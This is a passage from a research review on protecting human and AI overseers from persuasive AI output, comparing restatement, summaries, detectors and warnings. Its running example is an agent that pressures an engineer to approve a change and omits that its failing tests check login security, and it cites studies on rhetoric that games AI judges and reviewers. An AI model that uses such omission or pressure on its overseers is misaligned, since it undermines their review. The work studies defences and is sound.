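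| Bare list of claims | Request: approve the change. Claims: (1) the site loads faster; (2) 98% of the tests pass; (3) the change is safe. |
| Summary of at most ten words | Agent recommends approval: faster site, 98% of tests pass. |
| Opposing case added, rewriter sees only the message | For: the site loads faster and 98% of the tests pass. Against: 2% of the tests fail, and it is unknown what they cover. |
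| Opposing case added, rewriter sees the test results | For: the site loads faster and 98% of the tests pass. Against: all ten failing tests check login security. |

Sentence paraphrase changes the words and keeps everything else. The urgency and the appeal to "serious" teams survive because they are part of the message's meaning. Paraphrase could still help if a model had learned that some exact phrase persuades people, since overseers would no longer see it.

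Tone-stripping removes the urgency and social pressure but keeps the claims, their order and the argument that a 98% pass rate makes the change safe. If the release really did close at five o'clock, the engineer would need to know that, and keeping the deadline in the restatement would also keep some of the urgency.

A developer deciding what to remove could start with *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), which lists 28 kinds of edit drawn from earlier research and from 350 Americans who rewrote AI text. The edits include removing compliments, expressions of empathy, advice, moral judgments and stock customer-service phrases. But the participants were trying to make the text less human-like, not less persuasive, so some of their edits would make a restatement worse.

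Because a bare list also cuts the word "so", the engineer has to decide whether a 98% pass rate makes the change safe. With only three claims to read, it may be easier to notice that none of them covers the failing tests. But a claim can change when it loses its context. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had AI models condense persuasive texts into short factual statements. Two trained annotators both accepted about 91% of a sample of 200. Most of the errors were minor, such as turning "Introduce the law!" into "The law will be introduced." That error would matter more in an approval queue, because it turns a request into a report that somebody has already made the decision.

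A length cap limits the number of claims more than the other variants do, because the rewriter has to choose which to keep. A severe cap on both length and speed did weaken AI persuaders, though by less than a third. The agent's message here is so short that the summary loses little. But a cap can also create an omission that the original didn't have. If the agent had written forty sentences and honestly mentioned the failing login tests in the thirtieth, a ten-word summary could easily leave them out.

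Adding the opposing case is the only variant in which the rewriter looks for missing information. Even without the test results, the rewriter can work out that 2% of the tests fail and point out the omission. This is a useful alert, but the engineer still has to find out what the tests cover.

### What it takes to restore a missing fact

The first four variants leave out the login tests, and the meaning check would not flag the omission because the original left them out too. A rewriter with access to the test results can state the problem in one line.

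This is no longer strictly restatement. The rewriter adds a fact, which *The "10th Juror"* forbids, and the overseer now depends on the rewriter's judgment about which facts matter. The rewriter would also have to produce objections to good changes, and constant objections might only make overseers stricter. In the trial by Palod and colleagues, adding the case against an answer lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

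Giving the rewriter access to the test results also has limits. The results can show that a test failed, but not that the agent deleted a test or never wrote one. And if the rewriter can read the results, the engineer usually can too, so a link to the ten failing tests above the agent's message might help as much as any rewriting. The case for a rewriter is stronger when someone approves hundreds of changes a day and can't open the results for each one.

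### Traces that survive removal

A rewriter may not remove all of a text's tone, even though that is its job. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues tested this on 2,000 Amazon reviews, about half of them positive. They told models to make each review so neutral that nobody could tell whether the writer liked the product, while keeping all other information. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the original opinion from the rewritten text. If the models had removed every sign of that opinion, the classifier would have been right about 50% of the time.

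| Text given to the classifier | Opinion guessed correctly | Product type guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, plain paraphrase | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4, removal in one step | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, list the opinions and then remove them | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Human editors, list and then remove | 80.0% | 84.2% |

Paraphrasing removed no measurable opinion from the reviews, as in the invented example. Listing the opinions before rewriting worked best, and GPT-4 did this while preserving what kind of product the review was about. The three human editors did no better, though they rewrote only 152 reviews and their figures are very uncertain. The researchers suggest that opinion and content may be only partly separable in text. Editing a numerical representation of the review instead of its words lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.4%, but this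 method produces no readable text.

These results are less damaging to restatement than they first appear. A classifier can pick up statistical traces that no reader would notice, and the researchers report that humans sometimes found GPT-4's versions hard to classify. GPT-4 is also an old model. An overseer is supposed to know that the agent recommends approval, so it matters more whether the restatement still pressures them to agree, which this experiment didn't measure. Experiments that change only the wording and record people's verdicts are a better test of that.

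### Changes of meaning

A rewriter can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that all shifted the essays towards a more favourable view of self-driving cars.

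Narrow instructions did not prevent this. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the word "perhaps". When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models still used 40 to 87% more adjectives than the original drafts.

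The models also added emotion. In general revisions, positive language rose by 37 to 54% and negative language by 24 to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. Nobody had asked the models for neutral language, so a rewriter instructed to use it should add less emotion. The study's measure of shifts in meaning is also partly sensitive to style. The reversed comparison is harder to attribute to the instructions or the measure, because correcting grammar doesn't require changing a comparison.

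Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured how well a position survives when AI both writes and reads the text. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions and one of five positions on it, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument expressing that position. A fresh copy of the model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. With default settings, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time.

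Restatements changed moderate positions most often. GPT-5.4 kept "agree strongly" unchanged in 99.6% of cases, but kept plain "agree" in only 14.7% and plain "disagree" in 13.6%. Telling the model to check its work and giving it more time to reason raised its overall score from 59.3% to 77.5%, but its most common error was still turning moderate positions into stronger ones.

This test is strict because it counts a slip from "agree" to "agree strongly" as a failure, just like a complete reversal. The models also wrote their arguments from scratch, whereas a rewriter works from an existing text. Still, making a claim even slightly stronger could matter to an overseer. An engineer may run one more test if a change is described as "probably safe" but not if it is described as "safe". Summaries carry a similar risk, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI summaries frequently altered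 the political stance of news articles.

The direction of the drift is hard to predict. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, raises the concern that their preference for a positive tone could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. But when Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those without it. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with a standing instruction to lean the other way. The developer has to have each restatement compared with its original, and a model that misreads moderate positions may be a poor choice for that task.

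### Messages that the filter misses

Rewriting every message costs time and money, so an organisation might rewrite only those that a detector flags as persuasive. Modzelewski and colleagues tested whether AI detectors can reliably identify persuasive text. They took persuasive passages that people had written in news articles, diplomats' posts and an online debating forum, and had models rewrite them in several ways. Four models then tried to tell persuasive passages from ordinary ones.

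The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of persuasive passages that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Scores rose by about 5% on average when the rewriting made the persuasion stronger, and fell by about 20% when the instruction was to make it subtler and harder to detect while keeping the content. The pattern held in all six languages the researchers tried.

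The study measured detection, not the effect on readers, so the subtle versions may also have persuaded fewer people. But such a filter would catch the crude message about "serious teams" more reliably than a calm one that leaves out the login tests. An overseer might also trust a message more because it passed the filter. Rewriting every message avoids both problems but takes more work.

Training could widen the gap. If developers reward a model for approvals that overseers give after reading restated messages, urgency and flattery no longer increase its reward, but well-chosen facts and invented ones still do, because the restatement keeps them. The penalties that Wei and colleagues applied to their prosecutor models similarly reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts.

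### The rewriter's own idea of neutrality

Someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and models disagree about it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested three models on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, using passages that editors had marked as biased and the editors' corrected versions. The highest accuracy at telling them apart was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased, Mistral-Medium called too few, and GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions. Giving the models Wikipedia's full policy made no significant difference.

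If newer models have similar tendencies, the choice of rewriter affects what overseers see. They will lose parts of plain factual statements if the rewriter finds bias everywhere, and will still see persuasive language if it rarely finds any. In tests on news passages, the versions of *UnBias-Plus* that were better at reducing bias and leaving unbiased text alone were less precise about which words to change.

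GPT-4 was better at correcting bias than the models were at spotting it. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. But it also made many changes the editors hadn't, and it added more than it deleted, while the editors did the opposite. Crowdworkers who didn't know who had written each version still rated GPT-4's as more neutral 70% of the time. So a restatement can look neutral to readers and still contain changes nobody asked for, which an overseer who sees only the restatement can't notice.

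Human editors don't have a fixed standard either. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite the Wikipedia article on "clean coal technology", in which editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times over three years.

### Lost signs of doubt

If an AI writes "I think" more often when it is wrong and "certainly" more often when it is right, a careful overseer can use those words to tell good answers from bad ones, and removing them would lower d′. If the AI sounds certain whether or not it is right, the overseer learns nothing from these words, and removing them can only help. Whether to remove confidence wording depends on how well a particular model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy, which a developer can measure before deciding.

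The people who rewrote AI text for Cheng and colleagues treated doubt inconsistently. They often deleted it from statements of fact, because hedging seemed human to them. One answer hedged between a corgi, a Chihuahua and a Jack Russell terrier, and they rewrote it as a flat statement that all three breeds are popular pets. They also cut qualifications that the user had not asked for. But they often added words such as "may be" to opinions to sound more objective. A rewriter that copied these habits would hide doubt about facts and make firm recommendations seem tentative.

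They also corrected mistakes, including bad grammar and faulty arithmetic. In a restatement, this could be worse than leaving the flattery in. A contradiction in an agent's explanation gives the engineer good reason to look closer, and a rewriter that removes it makes a wrong answer look better. A safer instruction is to copy every hedge, contradiction and calculation exactly, even if the result reads badly.

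## What happens to judgments when only the wording changes

No published trial appears to have given some overseers an AI's original arguments and others neutral restatements of them. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept an answer the same and changed the text around it. Some used human judges and others used AI judges, but none used professional overseers. The changes ranged from swapping a few confident words to rewriting a whole argument.

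### Confident, neutral and hedged explanations

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest human test of tone-stripping. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgment about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, with a picture, a short description and the AI's step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had left out a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They varied the tone by changing only the words that express confidence. Confident versions used phrases such as "without doubt", hedged versions used words such as "might", and neutral versions fell in between.

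People reported an error in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Tone-stripping would turn a confident explanation into a neutral one, so in this experiment it would have raised the rate of reported errors by 6.5 percentage points.

Some of that gain may be false alarms. Across all tones, people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 15.5% of the sound ones. The rates for the three tones average 46%, which suggests that they cover both flawed and sound explanations. If so, a neutral tone may have made people more willing to report errors in any explanation without making them better at finding real ones.

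Tone also made no clear difference to people's agreement with the AI's judgment, which averaged 3.78 out of 7 for confident explanations and 3.85 for neutral ones. This result is discouraging for tone-stripping, because approving an answer is closer to agreeing with it than to looking for errors in its explanation.

Whether people caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the tone. They caught 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of inventions, but only 39.4% of missing steps. Missing steps, which a neutral restatement would not supply, were also the most common fault when the researchers examined unaltered explanations from six models.

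### Friendlier text and better ratings

Tone seems to have more effect when people rate how credible or good a message is. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a very conversational style or a less conversational one. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the false answers more credible in the more conversational style.

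Liao and Sundar also varied how people could check the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Before going on, a second group had to click a button to check whether evidence backed the answer. A third group could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no way to check. Nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw only the icon, and the people who clicked were less likely to accept false claims as accurate.

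McVerry's article, a university news report, doesn't report how large these effects were. People who chose to click may also have already been more sceptical. And because every answer was false, lower trust was always the right response, so the experiment can't show whether a drier assistant would have lost just as much credibility when its answers were true.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) measured ratings of replies that differed in tone but reached the same verdict. The replies answered posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and every reply told the poster that they were in the wrong. AI models rewrote the replies to be more receptive, for example by acknowledging the poster's point of view and softening the criticism. When 200 people compared the versions, they rated the receptive ones 1.50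 points out of 7 higher if a human had written the original, but only 0.13 points higher if an AI had. The rewriting changed the style of both kinds of reply a great deal, so the difference may have been smaller for the AI replies because they were already courteous enough.

These results matter most for raters. If raters reward a friendly tone, restating outputs before they score them would keep some of that preference out of the reward model. The small effect on AI-written replies suggests there may be little to remove. It is also unclear whether the preference should be removed, since participants thought the posters would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, which is an advantage in a reply that gives advice.

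### Rhetoric in an argument between two AIs

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how rhetoric affects people who have to find a correct answer. Each of 369 participants read an argument between two AIs about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. The evidence in the story stayed the same.

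The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Jargon was the only technique that changed just the wording. The longer speeches added a supporting reason, the fallacies changed the reasoning, and anchoring changed where information appeared. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

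Tone-stripping would remove the jargon but keep the extra reason and the order of the claims. Order may matter a lot. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain part of this gap.

### Wording that carries information

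*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much a rewriter could lose by removing the wrong words. In its experiment, 210 people reviewed a puzzle that a person and an AI had worked on together. The person had described a piece, the AI had placed one, and participants had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Different groups saw different messages about the moves, and one group could also see the board. The d′ values in the table are calculated from each group's average acceptance rates.

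| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, with doubt expressed only about wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the AI reported low confidence | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Generic message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

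People who saw a generic message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped them considerably, because they could compare it with the piece they wanted. A rewriter that reduced such a description to "the piece is in place" would remove that help, even though the shorter sentence is neutral and true.

Expressions of doubt helped even more when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them only to wrong moves. People then did about as well as those who could see the board. No real system can identify its errors that reliably. When the researchers instead used the AI's own confidence to decide which moves to hedge, about 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. People became stricter about both right and wrong moves, and d′ was lower than with the description alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

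So removing hedges would have done harm if they had been more common where the AI was wrong, but probably none when they came from the AI misjudging how confident to be.

### Plain and persuasive explanations for AI judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of wording, but with AI judges. Fourteen models looked at an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, and decided whether a proposed answer to a question about it was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The researchers kept each answer the same and changed the explanation that came with it.

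One version of the explanation gave a plain justification of the answer. Another gave the step-by-step reasoning a model had produced along with the answer. For the persuasive versions, a model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, including compliments, threats and time pressure. The model was told to preserve the evidence and not to make up visual details.

Without any explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. Plain justifications lowered this by 12.7 points and persuasive rewrites by 12.5. With either one, the judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They became more lenient (the criterion fell by 0.39 in both cases), but average d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed most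 of the effect.

The persuasive versions were rewrites of the step-by-step reasoning, so comparing the two shows roughly what removing the persuasive tone could achieve. The judges rejected 29.9% of wrong answers when they read the persuasive version and 28.6% when they read the original reasoning. Undoing the persuasive rewrite would not have helped them reject more wrong answers.

The amount of rhetoric also made no difference. Three AI models rated how rhetorical the explanations were, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated most rhetorical, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while dense information, rated least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

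Cai and colleagues also tried an explanation with the right tone but no specific content ("carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors"). It made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. It seems that the judges responded to specific support for the answer, and that careful-sounding language had little effect without it.

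The effect varied between models. When the eight open models read an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points on average. For four of the six commercial models, it fell by 4 to 13 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. The researchers set the commercial models to their lowest level of reasoning, so the results may overstate how easily a strong model would be misled when it has time to think. Persuasive explanations still lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on a set of easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time.

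### Instructions meant to protect the judge

Cai and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions of ten of the judges to test whether it would protect them from persuasive explanations. The table gives average rejection rates, with d′ and the criterion c calculated from those averages.

| Condition | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
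| Persuasive explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| "Be conservative" in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Caution that the explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Caution that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

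The two cautions had almost no effect. Telling the judges to be conservative worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 6 points, but it also made them reject more right answers. The clearest case is Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google. Its rejection of wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, and its rejection of right answers rose from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its d′ stayed at 0.64, so it had become much stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

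Summarising the explanation is the closest of these to neutral restatement, and it produced no gain on average. But this is a weak test of restatement, because the judges could still see the persuasive text, which real restatement would hide. They were also instructed to output only a letter for their verdict, so they had no written summary to work from.

### Paraphrased errors and rewritten papers

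A rewriter could also make errors harder to find. Xu and Gao (2026) tested something close to this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, using AI judges that read records of an AI agent playing a text game. Each record contained one planted error, and the judge had to identify which of 30 steps it occurred in. In one record, for example, the agent said a book was ready to be placed before it had found one.

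Another model paraphrased the agent's reasoning at the faulty step without being told that it contained the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both small enough to be due to chance. For GPT-4.1, the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4.9, so paraphrasing is unlikely to have seriously harmed its accuracy. Human reviewers checked 60 of the paraphrases and found that 56 kept the original meaning and 4 changed it slightly.

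By contrast, removing the agent's reasoning altogether lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 43.7 points, from 58.8% to about 15%. A restatement that reports only an agent's conclusions could therefore make its mistakes much harder to trace. But the reasoning in these records was not meant to persuade, so the experiment is better evidence about whether paraphrase is safe than about whether it protects against rhetoric.

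In peer review, presentation alone changed scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, took 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two AI models rewrite them in various ways, with instructions to keep the methods, results and scientific meaning. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites.

Emphasizing the evidence more raised the overall score AI reviewers gave a paper by 0.29 points on average, and emphasizing it less lowered the score by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Making the vocabulary and sentences more sophisticated or simpler changed the score by 0.02 points or less.

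A cautious rewrite is similar to neutral restatement, so these results suggest that restatement could lower scores. This would be useful if it mainly affected papers that oversell weak work, but emphasis on evidence and claims of novelty mattered most for both the papers that human reviewers had rated highly and those they had rated poorly. Restatement that made only some papers more modest could unfairly disadvantage good ones. The rewriters could also change captions, tables and the organisation of the text, which goes well beyond removing tone.

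Li and colleagues also told the AI reviewers to be strict, which lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers more or less sensitive to rhetoric. As with Gemma 3-12B, being stricter did not make them more discerning.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. In the text game, a judge can check the faulty step against earlier ones, and so can find the error however the agent words it. Someone who reads one health answer or rates advice about a family quarrel has much less to check against, and tone affected ratings in both cases. Reviewing a paper falls in between. If this pattern holds, restatement should matter least to an engineer who can run the tests and most to an overseer who has only the AI's message.

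The amount of rewriting matters too. Paraphrasing one step or simplifying a paper's vocabulary had almost no effect on judgments. The effects were larger when researchers changed which evidence a text emphasised or added a reason supporting one side. Those changes go beyond tone, and a faithful restatement would keep most of them.

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, tone changed how often people reported errors but not how much they agreed with the AI. An organisation that wants fewer bad approvals therefore can't assume that people will approve a text less often if they rate it as less credible.

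AI judges are only a rough guide to how people respond. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models judged whether each reply would succeed, and they were wrong 41 to 46% of the time. Their agreement with the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed much more with one another than with the posters, so adding more AI judges to an experiment would not make its results a better guide to how people respond.

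Assertive wording made replies more likely to persuade people but had no clear effect on the models, which also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did. Cai and colleagues' finding that rhetoric added nothing to a plain explanation may therefore be partly due to their use of AI judges. Still, a reply's length was the strongest predictor of persuasion for both people and models, which fits the evidence that the number of claims matters more than tone. The forum data also measure changes of opinion rather than correct verdicts, and models that predict opinions badly might resemble people more closely when they check an answer.

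There are some signs that AI judges respond as people do. When Park and colleagues asked six models to look for the same errors as their human participants, the models also found missing steps hardest to catch. The rewritten speeches in the detective stories, which the researchers had chosen because they swayed AI judges, also swayed people. AI judges may be good enough to check whether a restatement has lost anything and to choose difficult cases for a trial, but measuring how much a restatement protects people still requires human participants.

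### Whether neutral wording makes false claims more credible

Restatement could backfire if neutral wording makes a false claim more believable. Readers may take flattery or pressure as a sign that something is wrong, and a rewriter would remove that sign.

Liu and colleagues provide some support for this worry. After giving their verdicts in the detective stories, participants said whether they had noticed bias and which side it was on. Only 30% (88 people) correctly identified the side with the added rhetoric, and they had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But some of them may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Even if the rhetoric made some readers suspicious, it increased support overall for the side that used it, so removing it would have reduced that support.

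Most of the other human evidence also goes against the worry that neutral wording is more persuasive. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people found false health information less credible in the less conversational style. People in the study by Park and colleagues reported more errors in neutral explanations than in confident ones, and did not agree noticeably more with the neutral ones. The informing AI in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, changed beliefs about as much as the persuading one. The uncertainty range runs from 3.7 points less to 4.9 points more, so a neutral approach might be slightly more persuasive, but a large advantage is unlikely. The AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so the result can't show how neutral wording affects belief in a false claim.

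None of these experiments tested what happens when people know that a system has neutralised the text. An overseer might assume that the system has also checked the facts, and so trust a false claim more. This seems a more serious risk than the sober prose itself, but there is no direct evidence about it.

### The missing trial

A proper trial would use people who judge AI output at work, such as engineers who review code changes. They would review a mix of right and wrong answers, with their usual access to files and tests. Some of the wrong answers should come from models trained to win approval, since ordinary explanations may contain little rhetoric for a rewriter to remove.

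The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to read the AI's original argument, a tone-stripped version, a short list of its claims, or only the answer. The answer-only group is important because the AI judges in the experiment by Cai and colleagues rejected more wrong answers on average with no explanation than with a plain or persuasive one. If human reviewers also judge better without the AI's argument, hiding the argument would be simpler than rewriting it. The researchers should tell half of the reviewers who read restated versions that a system rewrote the text, to test whether knowing this makes them too trusting.

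Another group could read the original argument with labels that point out its manipulative tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that such labels reduced the average shift in belief towards a manipulative chatbot's goal from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. A labelled argument keeps the warning signs that restatement removes, so comparing labelling with restatement would show whether those signs are worth keeping.

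The trial would have to report how often each group accepted right answers and wrong ones separately. It would also need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers normally accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and restatement lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 8.6 percentage points, the average shift in the detective stories, without changing acceptance of right ones. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, each group would need to judge about 700 right answers and 700 wrong ones, and more if each reviewer judges many answers. In the trial by Palod and colleagues, each group made about 200 judgments in total.

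## Warning people before they read

Forewarning is probably the easiest defence for an organisation to adopt, because it takes only a short notice above the AI's message. Psychologists have run experiments on such warnings since the early 1960s, so there is far more evidence on them than on restatement. Warnings make people harder to persuade, but it is much less clear that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because nearly all the trials asked students or members of the public for opinions rather than answers that could be checked.

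### How warnings work

Someone who expects a sales pitch can prepare by recalling why they hold their own view, and can look for faults in the pitch as they hear it. Psychologists have also proposed a process called reactance, in which people resent the attempt to change their minds and hold on to their view without thinking much about the arguments.

Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003) pooled the experiments in two meta-analyses, one of attitudes measured after the message and the other of attitudes measured after the warning but before the message. In every experiment, the message argued against what participants already believed. The table gives average effects in standard deviations (d, not the d′ of signal detection). Negative numbers mean that warned people agreed with the message less than unwarned people did.

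| When researchers measured attitudes | Comparisons | Effect of the warning (d) |
|---|---|---|
| After the message, all topics | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message, topic that matters to the person | 6 | −0.92 |
| After the message, topic that matters little | 6 | −0.01 |
| After the message, with a distracting task following the warning | 3 | 0.20 |
| Before the message | 20 | 0.37 |

Thinking seems to make warnings work. Warnings no longer produced resistance when researchers gave people a distracting task afterward (the 0.20 in the table could be due to chance). The six experiments on how much a topic matters also suggest this. In most of them, researchers told students that a new university policy, such as extra final exams, would start either soon or only in several years. On average, warnings had a strong effect when the topic mattered to people and none when it didn't.

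A warning that stressed the speaker's wish to change people's minds produced about as much resistance (−0.45) as one that gave only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.42). This gives little support to reactance as an explanation, because the first warning should cause more resentment.

Warnings also made messages less persuasive but did not remove their effect. In seven comparisons with people who received neither a warning nor a message, people who received both still moved towards the message's position by 0.21 standard deviations.

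An auditor investigating one serious incident cares about the answer and has time to think, but someone approving the two-hundredth routine change of the day probably lacks both the motivation and the time. If these students are any guide, a warning banner would give that person almost no protection.

A more basic limitation is that the extra thinking is one-sided. Warned people mostly come up with arguments for what they already believe, which protects them if they were right to begin with but otherwise entrenches their mistake. If warnings made people more discerning, weak arguments should lose more of their force than strong ones. Wood and Quinn tested this and found no significant difference, but with only 17 comparisons they could easily have missed a moderate one.

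### When warnings backfire

People who expected a persuasive message moved towards its position before they heard it (last row of the table). The shift was large when the warning described the speaker as an expert (0.71) and absent when it described the speaker as a peer (−0.04). It was also larger when people learned that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88) than when only the experimenter said it was persuasive (0.34).

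Wood and Quinn explain this shift as a way of protecting one's pride. People feel gullible when someone persuades them, so if they expect to lose the argument, they concede early and can tell themselves that they agreed all along. The shift disappeared when experimenters announced that the message had been cancelled. When the topic mattered to people personally, they moved away from the expected position instead, by 0.31.

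A notice that an AI system has out-argued most expert reviewers would have both features that encouraged early agreement. Early agreement probably matters little for overseers who go on to read the AI's argument, since people resisted on average in the 17 comparisons made after a message. It could matter for reviewers who see the notice and approve the work without reading further.

In one experiment, warned people were more persuaded than unwarned people after the message (by 0.32), though the difference could be due to chance. The first-year students who took part cared little about the topic, which was joining the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme.

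### Arguing less with an AI

If warnings work by prompting people to argue back, it matters how much people already argue with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move everyone towards the opposite of their starting view.

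People who thought their partner was an AI changed their minds more. They also openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they try less hard when they think they can't.

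Three changes reduced or removed the AI's advantage over a supposed human. People argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and when they were given the goal of persuading it. When people read a message they couldn't answer, the AI was no more persuasive than a supposed human. An overseer who reads a single restated message is in a similar position. But the researchers compared the same text attributed to an AI or a human, so the result doesn't show that a one-way message is less persuasive than a conversation.

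The effect may not extend to every subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that chatbots reduced these beliefs whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Conspiracy theories involve far more checkable claims than a preference for morning exercise does, so people's habits of arguing may matter less when there is more evidence to discuss.

It is also doubtful that arguing more with the AI would help overseers. When the consultants at BCG challenged GPT-4, it responded with more intense persuasion. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed 399 conversations from an earlier experiment in which people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. People who reached the wrong answer had sent more messages on average (5.6) than those who reached the right one (4.5). Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this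 doesn't show that questioning an AI does harm, but it gives no sign that more questioning helped.

### A short warning about chatbots

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning written for conversations with AI. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The 3,208 participants, all American adults, gave their views on a political topic, talked to a model instructed to change those views, and then gave their views again.

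In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of them saw an extra line stating which answer the model was told to argue for. The models nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, but the direction was random for people who began near the middle of the scale.

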